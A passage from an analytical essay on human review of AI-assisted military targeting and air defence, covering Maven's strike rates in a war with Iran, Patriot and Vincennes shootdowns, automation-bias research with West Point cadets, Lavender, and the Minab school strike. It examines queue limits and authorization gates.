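The log should keep expired nominations separate from those an officer rejected, as with the halts and denials in Fernandez's design. The software should be allowed to propose an expired target again only with fresh evidence.

Expiry also affects the order in which reviewers should take nominations. If they always take the oldest first, each one they reach has already waited almost 20 minutes. If they take the newest first, and one arrives every minute, they see evidence that is about a minute old. The same number of nominations expire either way, but with newest first the reviewers spend their time on trucks that are more likely to still be there.

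### Ranking decides what people see

Most targeting staffs would want to see the most important proposals first. Hvylya, citing the *Washington Post*, reports that Maven ranked its suggested targets in Iran by strategic importance. When reviewers can keep up, ranking affects only how long each proposal waits. By Little's law, if the queue stays the same length, moving some proposals forward makes the others wait longer. Suppose the average wait is 20 minutes and a third of the proposals are for launchers. If priority cuts the average wait for launchers to five minutes, the average for everything else rises to 27.5 minutes.

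When reviewers can't keep up, the ranking determines which nominations they see. If the 60 nominations are 20 launchers and 40 other vehicles, the team reviews every launcher and only ten of the others. If the software mislabels ten more vehicles as launchers, they fill those ten places and nobody reviews anything else. The officers still decide on every strike, but the software and whoever wrote its ranking rules determine which proposals reach them. Reserving a few reviews each hour for randomly chosen low-ranked proposals would give the staff some chance of noticing a bad ranking.

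Corrections need to bypass the queue and any rate limit. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) describe in *Beyond Targeting* how a force may hit civilians or its own troops if planners move a target to the no-strike list while colleagues are working from an older copy. A warning that a truck is really an ambulance should not wait behind 120 new nominations.

### The pace of the war with Iran

The most detailed official account of Maven's output comes from Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. In his *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), he told a House subcommittee in May that Maven and a related data platform had enabled US forces to strike "upwards of 13,000 targets" in Iran. He told a conference that this took 38 days, an average of 342 targets a day, or one every 4.2 minutes. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Al-Monitor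 (2026) cites a CSIS figure of 300 to 500 a day after three weeks.

Stanley said in one passage that the systems had compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and in another that the time needed to synchronize targeting across US Central Command's area had fallen from weeks to hours. He did not define either measure, and they probably cover different parts of the process. If the "seconds" include human approval, nobody had time for a careful review, but if they cover only the computer's share of the work, they don't measure how long people took. A process that takes hours gives people time to review targets, though they may not use it for that.

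An earlier claim covers more of the process. In 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, whose agency then ran part of Maven, said that one targeting cell in an exercise had cut the time "from sensing to target engagement" from hours to minutes (Breaking Defense, 2025). If that time includes every step from sensing to firing, any review during the exercise took minutes at most.

Stanley did not give the number of reviewers in his testimony. He said that Maven had more than 50,000 users and that the number had quadrupled, but many of them have nothing to do with approving strikes. The military also uses Maven for logistics, supply chains and budget data, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026).

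The best public staffing figure is about 20 people, the size of the targeting cell that the 18th Airborne Corps used in exercises. The table below shows how much time a cell of that size would have per target in the war if each person worked 12 hours a day. It also shows the time per target if every target had to pass through a single approval post that was open around the clock. The last row uses a figure from the journalist Katrina Manson, who told GZERO Media (2026) that language models had raised the number of targets Maven could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000.

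| Targets per day | Staff time per target, cell of 20 | Time per target at one approval post |
|---|---|---|
| 342 (average over 38 days) | 42 minutes | 4.2 minutes |
| 1,000 (first 24 hours) | 14 minutes | 86 seconds |
| 5,000 (reported capacity) | 2.9 minutes | 17 seconds |

These figures are not estimates of what happened. The real staff may have been much larger, and several officers may have had authority to approve strikes. The cell would also have spent time on targets it rejected, and nobody has published how many there were. If it examined three nominations for every target struck, the 42 minutes would fall to 14.

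Officers may also have reviewed many targets long before the attack. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* counts 1,450 industrial targets among the 13,000, and a factory can be on a list for years. In the usual air strike planning cycle, the target list closes 36 hours before the day of the attack. The strike rate on the first day could therefore be much higher than the review rate.

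The total number of strikes doesn't show whether reviewers were overwhelmed or how long they spent on each target. Five people spending ten minutes on each target could review 30 an hour, or 720 a day if they worked around the clock, about twice the wartime average. Manson, who has interviewed many of the people involved, told GZERO Media that the process now moves so fast that the ability to cross-check is eroding. Journalists have reported review times for Lavender, a program that Israel used in Gaza, but the Pentagon has published no such figure for Maven.

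### The case for speed

Admiral Brad Cooper argued in March 2026 that AI lets leaders make better decisions "faster than the enemy can react", as quoted in Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. Speed matters most for targets that move or shoot, such as a launcher that may fire before anyone approves a strike on it.

Slow planning also makes it hard to use new information. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recall that in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, General Tommy Franks was frustrated at having to wait three or four days to strike a couple of dozen targets that had become new priorities. Adding a late target means moving aircraft, crews and fuel, and each change causes others. Software could work through these changes in minutes, and the staff could use the time saved to strike sooner or to examine the plan more carefully. But Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco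 warn that because the software makes everything else so quick, commanders may feel pressure to cut the time and people available for difficult judgements.

A large war could require a pace that existing staffs can't match. *Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict*, from the NATO-linked air power centre JAPCC, argues that the alliance can't handle hundreds of targets a day. It proposes using AI and cloud computing to raise capacity more than tenfold without adding human targeteers. Each target would get less than a tenth of the staff time it gets now. If Cukor's 3% is about right, staff could still spend as long analysing each target, but only if the software took over nearly all the data collection and none of the analysis.

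These are good arguments for faster planning, but most of them don't count against flow control. In the original example, five reviewers complete 30 reviews an hour with or without a limit. Without one, they spend the fourth hour looking at evidence that is about two hours old, while a short queue lets them approve strikes when the targets are still there. By limiting the flow, a force gives up the chance to strike the other 30 targets with less review or none. A commander facing a missile attack may reasonably want to do that, but should decide to do it deliberately rather than let it happen because the queue is full.

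### Does any fielded system have such a limit?

No public source appears to show that fielded targeting software matches the rate of its proposals to the number of people available to review them. CSIS describes Maven in detail but mentions no such limit. Osborn, in an article for the defence site *Warrior Maven*, quotes David Jedynak, an executive at the military electronics company Curtiss-Wright, asking how to ensure "we're throttling the information at the right rate" for people to absorb. Jedynak raises this as a question for designers and doesn't describe a product that does it.

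Pentagon officials have publicly worried about other limits. Stanley told the conference that his biggest fear about computing power was "can we keep up?" In September he said the war had shown the need to plan operations against a 90-day picture of munitions stocks. A shortage of bombs limits the number of strikes, but it doesn't stop software from sending reviewers more proposals than they can examine.

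Commanders may still control the flow in ways the public can't see. The head of a targeting cell could tell the staff to pass on only 30 nominations an hour, or a unit could build a limit into its own version of the workflow. Congress may not know about such limits either. Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, told NOTUS that he lacked the detail to know whether a person always approves strikes (*House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*).

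The data needed to answer this question probably exist. Maven carries a target from the analyst who validates it to the officer who approves it, so its records could show when each opened the file and made a decision. The Pentagon could publish the typical review time, and how it changed on the busiest days, without identifying any targets.

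## What happened when air defence systems outpaced their operators?

Although an army can slow down its own targeting software, its air defence crews have to keep up with an enemy's missiles, so they have worked close to machine speed for decades. Inquiries into their mistakes provide the longest public record of how people respond to a computer's recommendation when they have very little time. Official accounts of the best-documented mistakes describe a person deciding to fire.

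### Modes and seconds

In an air defence system, a radar detects an object, a computer compares its course and speed with stored descriptions of threats, and a launcher fires. Most such systems have a manual and an automatic mode, according to *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021). The American Patriot missile system also has a semi-automatic mode.

| Mode | What the software does | What the operator does | If the operator does nothing |
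|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Detects and tracks objects | Chooses the target and orders the launch | No shot |
| Semi-automatic | Also classifies objects and recommends targets | Approves the launch | No shot |
| Automatic | Also launches | Watches, and can stop an attack | The system fires |

The first two modes require the operator's consent, while the third allows only a veto. In Patriot's automatic mode, once the operator has put the system into "ready" status, it can fire without further action from the operator.

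Bode and Watts collected reported response times, measured from detecting a target to firing at it in automatic mode. Several short-range systems, including the Goalkeeper gun and the Crotale missile, take about six seconds. Russia's long-range S-400 takes nine or ten. An operator has to notice a mistake and stop the shot within that time. One who needs four seconds to notice and three to stop the launch would be too late with a six-second system. Scharre (2016) argues in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that the harm a supervised weapon can do depends partly on the delay before a person corrects it.

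In the consent modes, the operator must approve while the target can still be intercepted, so the deadline depends on the target. Bode and Watts argue that at machine speed, approval becomes in practice a veto with a time limit. Operators may experience it that way, but if they do nothing, a system that needs approval still holds fire, while one that only allows a veto fires.

### The Tornado

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States and four allies deployed about 60 Patriot units to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, the units had no general mission to shoot down aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

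Just before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery detected it, and the battery's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery's crew. The battery sent an electronic *identification friend or foe* (IFF) challenge, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but the Tornado did not answer. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They launched a missile, which killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

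The Royal Air Force's inquiry, set out in the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that the computer's description of an anti-radiation missile covered many types from around the world and was so broad that a descending Tornado matched it. It also found that the aircraft's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that gave the crew no warning. The battery could send the encrypted challenge but had not loaded the codes for a simpler one that all coalition aircraft used. Its main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider airspace.

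US Central Command's investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within their procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

An authorization gate that only checked for human approval would not have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot crew approved the shot. The weakness was the identification rule, which treated the lack of a reply as a sign of a hostile missile. A fail-closed rule could have blocked firing on an object that didn't reply until a second source confirmed what it was. This would have protected the Tornado, but it could also have stopped the crew from firing at a real anti-radiation missile, which wouldn't reply either.

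A working link would probably have prevented the shootdown. The inquiry thought that a crew with a better picture of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. Loading the missing codes would have been less certain to help, since a power failure could have stopped the Tornado from replying to either challenge. The inquiry also found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. A short compulsory pause might therefore have prevented the shootdown, though against a real missile it would have used up part of the minute the crew had to respond.

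### The F/A-18

Ten days later, two US Navy F/A-18s were passing near Karbala, in central Iraq, on their way back to their aircraft carrier. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's findings. One Patriot battery mistook one of the jets for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also concluded that the jet was a missile heading for the battery and the troops it was defending. Hearing each other's reports made the batteries and the command centre more confident. The command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the jet's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

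The public summary did not explain how the operators mistook the jet for a faster missile, and the military disciplined nobody. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a reworked copy of a news report, adds that soldiers broke standard launch procedures but gives no details. Bode and Watts write that US forces used Patriot in automatic mode during the invasion, but according to the summary, this launch resulted from an order.

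The link between the batteries and the command centre worked, and it spread the mistake. Requiring two of three posts to agree would also have failed, because all three agreed. Agreement is good evidence when the sources make different kinds of mistakes, but these were all Patriot units. The people controlling the jet were the most likely to know what it was. The Defense Science Board found that the links and shared tracking needed to combine information from Patriot, radar aircraft and Navy ships were "simply not there". A fail-closed rule would have helped only if it had required confirmation from outside the Patriot units.

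US forces then adopted a similar rule. According to Bode and Watts, Patriot crews had to get specific authorization from the Air Force's controlling authority before each engagement. They quote an Army researcher who said the decision "took Patriot out of the fight", because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for crews to ask permission. Such evidence of a strict consent rule's drawbacks in practice is rare.

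### Rare errors and trusting crews

US Patriot units carried out eleven engagements in the invasion, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The coalition flew some 41,000 sorties, and the Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If they did so two million times, a system that mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile only once in a million observations would still make two mistakes, which is a lot compared with nine real missiles. A crew that sees a missile symbol should therefore consider how many friendly aircraft are in the area, as well as how often the computer is right.

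The Army had not prepared its crews to do this. Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) reviewed the shootdowns for the Army Research Laboratory at the request of a general who worried about operators' "absolute trust in automation". Tests had already shown that the software sometimes misclassified objects, but the operators' training did not include this information. Operators practised set routines, and units often put inexperienced people in important posts. Officers had also trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything in the air, according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

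Hawley treats the shootdowns as cases of automation bias, but puts much of the responsibility on earlier decisions by designers, trainers and commanders. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado also had very few ways to check the computer. More scepticism might have made them wait, but it couldn't have helped them identify what was approaching.

### USS Vincennes

In 1988 the crew of an American cruiser made the opposite mistake and misread a computer that was largely right. Bode and Watts reconstruct the case from the Pentagon's investigation and later accounts. On 3 July, USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that both airliners and military aircraft used. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly tracked the Airbus as it climbed, but the crew took it for an Iranian F-14 fighter and told the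 captain that it was descending towards them. Four minutes after the aircraft first appeared on radar, he ordered a missile launch that killed all 290 people on board.

Part of the confusion may have come from how the system labelled aircraft. Aegis automatically changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131, and 4474 then went to a Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. The captain did not know about the change, so someone who looked up the old number could have found an aircraft that really was descending. The airliner also did not answer radio warnings, which the crew took as a sign of hostility, although its pilot was probably not listening to those channels.

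Another American ship, USS Sides, received the same radar data. Its captain decided that the aircraft wasn't behaving like a fighter and did not fire. The Vincennes was in a gunfight, however, and the Pentagon's investigators thought stress was probably a significant factor. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence that the Sides, which did not have Aegis, was helped by its simpler system.

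Fail-closed authorization that only checked the captain's authority would have made no difference, because he had that authority. The ships' data link was also working. A gate that compared the reasons for a shot with the sensor record might have caught the error. For example, if the order had depended on the aircraft descending, the gate would have blocked it, because the radar showed the aircraft climbing.

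The captain of the Vincennes also had a recent reason to fear waiting. In May 1987, the captain of USS Stark decided not to fire on an approaching Iraqi aircraft. The aircraft fired two missiles that killed 37 sailors, and the Navy then gave its commanders more freedom to shoot. If firing by mistake kills 290 people and wrongly holding fire kills 37, holding fire leads to fewer deaths on average when the chance that the aircraft is an airliner is above about 11%. The Vincennes crew could not have calculated that chance in four minutes, but they could have checked whether the aircraft was climbing.

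### When the crew could not get an answer

The clearest case for refusing by default comes from Tehran. On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran had attacked bases housing American troops in Iraq, an Iranian air defence crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing all 176 people on board. Iranian commanders said the crew had been warned of cruise missiles and mistook the airliner for one. According to the Iranian account that Bode and Watts cite, the operator tried to get authorization from higher command but couldn't get through because of jamming or heavy network traffic. He had about ten seconds to decide and fired without authorization.

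If that account is accurate, a gate that required approval from higher command would have prevented the shootdown, and a working communications link might have too. But the gate would also have stopped the crew from firing at a real cruise missile while their communications were down.

More than twenty years after the Patriot shootdowns, the US Navy had a very similar accident. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg was defending a carrier group in the Red Sea against drones and missiles from Yemen's Houthi movement. It mistook two returning F/A-18s for missiles and fired at both. The first jet was hit, and its crew ejected and survived. The missile fired at the second passed just behind it. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's data link had repeatedly failed in the preceding days and hours. The ship's IFF was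 not working either, and the sailors on watch did not know. Investigators still concluded that the captain's decision to fire was wrong, given the information he had.

A fail-closed check on the ship's own equipment could have helped here, because a missing IFF reply is evidence about an aircraft only if the ship can receive replies. If the gate had tested the IFF first, it could have reported that identification was unavailable and halted the engagement until the captain had other evidence. The Tornado is a harder case because the battery's encrypted IFF was working and the fault was on the aircraft.

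The Gettysburg case also shows how slow a veto can be. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* quotes the investigators' finding that the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement.

### How control erodes

Bode and Watts studied how such systems had changed the operator's role over time, in a study that the University of Southern Denmark published with the campaign group Drone Wars UK. They catalogued 28 air defence systems that at least 60 states have used, recording each system's automatic functions and upgrades and, where they could find them, its response time and the number of targets it can handle at once. They then examined the Patriot shootdowns and three airliner disasters: Flight 655, Flight 752, and Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which a Buk missile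 destroyed over Ukraine in 2014.

They conclude that human control eroded through a series of upgrades, without any single decision to hand it over. Each upgrade gave the software another task and left the operator controlling the weapon less and watching it more. The operator's remaining job is small but extremely difficult, because after long periods with little to do, she has seconds to spot a mistake in a process she no longer carries out. Hawley, writing about Patriot alone, also found that its users had reached the situation of 2003 "by degrees".

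Bode and Watts argue that operators have meaningful control only if they understand how the system chooses targets and where it fails, know enough about the situation, and can question the system's recommendations and stop an attack. By these tests, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado lacked meaningful control, even though they decided to launch.

The evidence for erosion of human control is stronger for Patriot than for the other 27 systems. The catalogue relies on manufacturers, defence ministries, think tanks and journalists, and Bode and Watts describe its entries as indicative. A response time shows how fast a system can fire, but not how long operators have to decide in a typical fight or how often they use automatic mode. The case studies are all disasters, so they can show how control fails but not how often. Flight 655 fits the theory less well than Patriot because a crew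 that trusted its computer more might have seen that the aircraft was climbing.

### What automatic defence has stopped

The Patriot units that shot down two friendly aircraft also protected troops. Iraq fired nine ballistic missiles at areas the units were defending, and the Defense Science Board found that they engaged all nine, with eight confirmed successes and one probable success. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. US Central Command told Boese (*Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*) that Patriot units held fire on six other missiles because of where those missiles were going to land.

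Militaries have exaggerated such figures before. After the 1991 Gulf War, officials claimed that Patriot had destroyed 79% of the Scud missiles fired at Saudi Arabia, while a congressional inquiry put its success rate across the war below 9%. The 2003 results are more credible because other sensors confirmed them, though the missiles Iraq fired that year were fairly slow and did not break up in flight as the Scuds had.

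The Defense Science Board called Patriot's operating procedure "largely automatic" and thought heavy missile attacks would require this. It still recommended more operator control, because the crews in 2003 faced a few missiles among thousands of friendly flights. Automatic fire is easier to justify when many missiles are coming and friendly aircraft are elsewhere, and a commander could change the mode as conditions change. But the commander would need to know which aircraft are nearby, and the cases of the Patriot crew in Kuwait and the Gettysburg's sailors show how easily a force can lose track of them.

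### Bullfrog and the new gun turrets

Cheap drones have brought this problem to much smaller units. In April 2025 the Marine Corps (2025) announced that it would deploy counter-drone systems across its units that year. In July 2026 Allen Control Systems said the Marines had chosen its Bullfrog turret for their air defences, according to Military Times' *US Marine Corps turns to AI-powered Bullfrog as drone threats expand* (2026). The first contract, for a prototype, is worth $6.2 million.

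Bullfrog is a 300-pound robotic mount that aims an ordinary machine gun. The Firearm Blog's *Marine Corps Pairs Autonomous M240 Turret w/ Expeditionary Air Defense* explains that it will join a system, carried on two light vehicles, that first tries to jam approaching drones. The gun is for drones that jamming doesn't stop, including those that fly without a radio link.

In the published descriptions of Bullfrog, a person approves each shot. TechSpot reports that the turret finds, identifies and tracks targets by itself, then presents them to an operator for approval. The manufacturer also says that an operator must give the command to fire. But The Firearm Blog reports that the turret has both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. As with Anduril's Altius drone, the approval rule could be a physical lock or only an instruction to the crew.

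The difference matters because a group of drones would leave little time for consent. Suppose seven drones approach together at 40 metres a second. They would cover Bullfrog's longest advertised range, 1,500 metres, in 37.5 seconds. That gives one operator just over five seconds for each drone, including the time the gun needs to aim and fire. In an Army exercise, Bullfrog hit all seven drones within its range, according to a company account in Defense and Munitions. An assessment of human control would also need to include how long the operators took to approve each shot.

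According to the same account, more than 40 soldiers qualified on Bullfrog, a machine gun turret far simpler than Patriot, in under 30 minutes. That may be enough time to learn the controls, but it would be hard to also teach soldiers to recognise when the computer is wrong. The Patriot crews lacked practice in this, even though they knew their controls.

An automatic mode would make the most sense against a swarm of drones with no friendly aircraft nearby, and US policy makes some allowance for supervised defensive weapons. But TechSpot reports that Bullfrog also appears able to target people on the ground. If so, a crew that switched off the consent requirement to stop a swarm would need a separate lock to keep the gun from targeting people.

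## Does a required approval amount to human judgement?

In most of the air defence accidents, someone with the authority to fire chose to fire, so a gate that only checked for approval would have allowed the launch. Such a gate can confirm that an officer approved a strike, but not that she examined the target first.

Suppose the targeting software proposes a strike on the truck with the missile launcher, and the major approves it after four seconds, using a valid token. To exercise judgement, she would have needed time to look at the evidence, some of which should have come from outside the program that proposed the strike. She would also have needed to know what kinds of mistakes the program makes. Refusing has to be a real option too, which it isn't if a colleague will approve the strike anyway or if she has to justify every refusal to a general.

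Designers can have the gate check for some of this, but only indirectly.

| What the officer needs | What the gate can check | What it cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Time | How long the file was open | Whether she was reading it |
| Independent information | Whether she opened a second source | Whether the second source copied the first |
| Understanding of the software | Whether she passed a course | Whether she would recognise this particular error |
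| A real option to refuse | How often she has refused | Whether she was afraid to |

People can easily get around checks such as a minimum review time. If the gate rejects any approval given within a minute of a file being opened, a hurried officer can open ten files at once, wait a minute and approve them all. To find out whether people are exercising judgement, someone has to test what they do when the software is wrong.

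### An experiment at West Point

Very few researchers have run that test on soldiers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports a May 2025 experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point.

Cadets classified pictured aircraft as friendly or hostile, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They completed five untimed practice rounds, then ten rounds with a limit of seven or ten seconds, in which part of the aircraft was hard to see. In most rounds, the cadet gave an answer, saw a recommendation from an "AI" or a "human analyst", and could then keep or change the answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

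The comparison group came from an earlier run of the same experiment, in which Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, in 2022. Kahn and colleagues used the 702 participants who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the full sample, Horowitz and Kahn found that automation bias followed a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are the most overconfident.

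In the easier trials, the picture always contained enough information to work out the right answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. Both figures understate the bias because they include trials in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate that, when the AI was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and the public 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%), after adjusting for differences such as age and sex.

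Skill at recognising aircraft could explain part of the gap, but the gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for scores in the practice rounds. The cadets got 77% right in those rounds and the public got 52%, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have little reason to resist advice.

They suggest that West Point's teaching about AI and high-stakes decisions may explain the difference. Their results are compatible with this but don't establish it. After they controlled for group, knowledge of and experience with AI did not predict who followed bad advice. The cadets also answered three years after the public, when many more people had used chatbots and seen them make mistakes.

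The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues view this favourably because the cadets were responding to evidence about reliability. In the experiment, however, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. An army that tells its reviewers that a targeting system has passed extensive tests should expect them to question it less. Questioning it less would be sensible if the tests resembled the war the system is now in, but dangerous otherwise.

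Kahn and colleagues also looked for the opposite error, *algorithm aversion*, which means rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. They report it in about 45% of trials in both groups, but they count everyone who received correct advice and kept their answer. Judging by the number of trials, this appears to include people whose first answer was already right, so the figure is poor evidence that soldiers ignore good advice.

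The cadets' low rate of automation bias is encouraging, but they were students looking at pictures, with a small course bonus for taking part and no lives at risk. Every scored decision had a limit of seven or ten seconds, so the results don't show how much better they would have done with ten minutes. Experienced officers who have worked with one system for a year might trust it more than the cadets trusted an unfamiliar adviser, or they might have learned where it fails.

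The experiment also tested only errors of *commission*, in which someone follows wrong advice. It did not test errors of *omission*, in which someone fails to act because the machine gave no warning. For example, a reviewer who has seen the software mark hospitals on the map may assume that an unmarked building isn't a hospital.

### What design and training can change

The cadets had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's, an advantage many targeting staff lack. In Maven, the AI flags an object and an analyst then checks the label. Someone who starts with a picture labelled "launcher" has to find a reason to disagree, rather than work out unaided what the picture shows. Since nobody in the experiment saw the AI's answer first, it can't show how much this advantage helped.

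A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the software's output and verify it independently. Explanations from the software help less reliably. Those that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

On the major's screen, this would mean hiding the software's label until she has entered her own identification. If the two differ, the gate could block the strike until someone resolves the difference. The screen could also prominently show the date of the newest image and require her to open a source that the software didn't use. These changes would all slow reviews.

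More accurate software can weaken the human check. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. The table below uses invented figures to show how this could work.

| | Less accurate software | More accurate software |
|---|---|---|
| Targets proposed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong targets | 200 | 50 |
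| Share of errors that reviewers catch | 80% | 40% |
| Wrong targets that reviewers stop | 160 | 20 |
| Wrong targets that get through | 40 | 30 |

The better software leads to fewer wrong strikes, even though its reviewers do less to prevent them, so a commander could reasonably prefer it. But if the commander responds to its success by doubling the number of proposals, 60 wrong targets get through, each with a valid approval. The commander could check whether reviewers are catching a smaller share of errors by planting some among the proposals.

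### Twenty seconds for each target

The best-known report of a very short review concerns Lavender, a program that the Israeli military used in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, who said that early in the war Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing an attack, mainly to check that the person was a man. The sources also said the military knew that the program was wrong in about 10% of cases.

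One person spending 20 seconds on each name could get through 37,000 names in 206 hours, or about five working weeks. Spending ten minutes on each would take three years.

Checking that the target is a man would catch some errors, since the militants the program was meant to find were men. It would miss the error if the target was a man who shared a militant's name or had taken over a militant's old phone. If 100 of every 1,000 names were wrong and most of those belonged to men, most of the errors would pass the check.

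The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that it was lawful.

Kahn and colleagues also doubt the 20-second account, calling the early reports of decisions in seconds "likely incorrect" in a footnote that draws on later Washington Post reporting. They think Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept.

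These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a rule can require an independent examination while the people who apply it spend 20 seconds on each name. Commanders can also accept a 10% error rate and then expect quick approvals. An officer who approved names quickly would then be following policy, so automation bias would be the wrong explanation. Kahn and colleagues argue more generally that if staff are required to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the responsibility lies with the senior people who wrote the rules.

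Abraham's account of review times relies on anonymous officers, and the Israeli military's denial relies on its written rules, so neither can establish how long a typical review took. As with Maven, that would require records of when each officer opened a file and when they made a decision.

### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States, Israel and Iran, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Early reports put the death toll at 168 or at least 175, but later counts are lower. In April an Iranian prosecutor reduced the official toll from 168 to 156. The monitoring group Airwars (2026) has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, all aged 13 or younger. A United Nations fact-finding mission also counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus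 Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

The available official findings indicate that American forces were probably responsible for the air strike on the girls' school. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) cites two US officials who said that a military investigation had preliminarily reached this conclusion. CBS News' *Iran says a girls' school was hit by a deadly air strike* describes a preliminary assessment that the United States had not meant to hit the school and may have relied on outdated information.

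The UN mission went further in September, finding reasonable grounds to believe that US forces carried out the strike and that it was a war crime, according to Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026). It found no evidence that anyone had used the school for military purposes. It concluded that the United States had acted on insufficiently verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The mission considered this worse than negligence because, in its view, US forces knew there was a substantial risk that the building was civilian. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than the proof a criminal court would need. The Pentagon had not published its own findings by late October, almost eight months after the strike.

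Evidence of the school had been publicly available for years. The school stood beside a base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and had once been part of the same compound. A Washington Post analysis of satellite images, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that separate entrances had been added by early 2016. An outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. The school also had a website, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

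The most detailed account of the checks inside the US military is a Bloomberg report, summarised by EconoTimes, that draws on people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. According to the report, military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven recommended it for attack on the first day. Bloomberg also reported that some staff at US Central Command trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role.

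The UN mission describes a poorly verified report about a commander, while Bloomberg's sources describe an old label that nobody had corrected. Both may have contributed, since a report that a commander was in a building would seem more plausible if the records listed the building as military.

No published official investigation has attributed the error to AI. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators were examining whether AI models or other data programs were to blame. Bloomberg's sources describe overconfidence in Maven, but also a record that was already wrong, so a program that ranked its data perfectly could still have recommended the school. Bloomberg described Maven as informing a human decision. David Petraeus, a retired general and former head of Central Command, said in October that he believed a person had made the final call, though this was his own assessment.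 The published accounts don't establish who approved the strike, how long that person spent on it or what the screen showed.

If an officer did approve the strike, a basic authorization gate would have allowed it, because the command and the token would have contained the same coordinates. A check against the target database would have shown the site as military, and asking three more officers to check the same database would not have helped. Somebody had to compare the record with a source that didn't depend on it, such as a recent satellite image or the school's website.

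A stricter fail-closed rule could have forced that comparison. The gate could require a signed civilian-harm assessment and an image from the past month for every fixed target. A missing assessment would then count as a missing authorization. Staff cuts would reduce the number of targets US forces could attack, not just the number anyone checks, as happens under a looser rule.

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. A small team could not have assessed them all that day, and commanders would have been tempted to waive the requirement or have somebody sign without looking. But the school was a fixed site, so planners could have checked it months before the war.

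### The hearing in September

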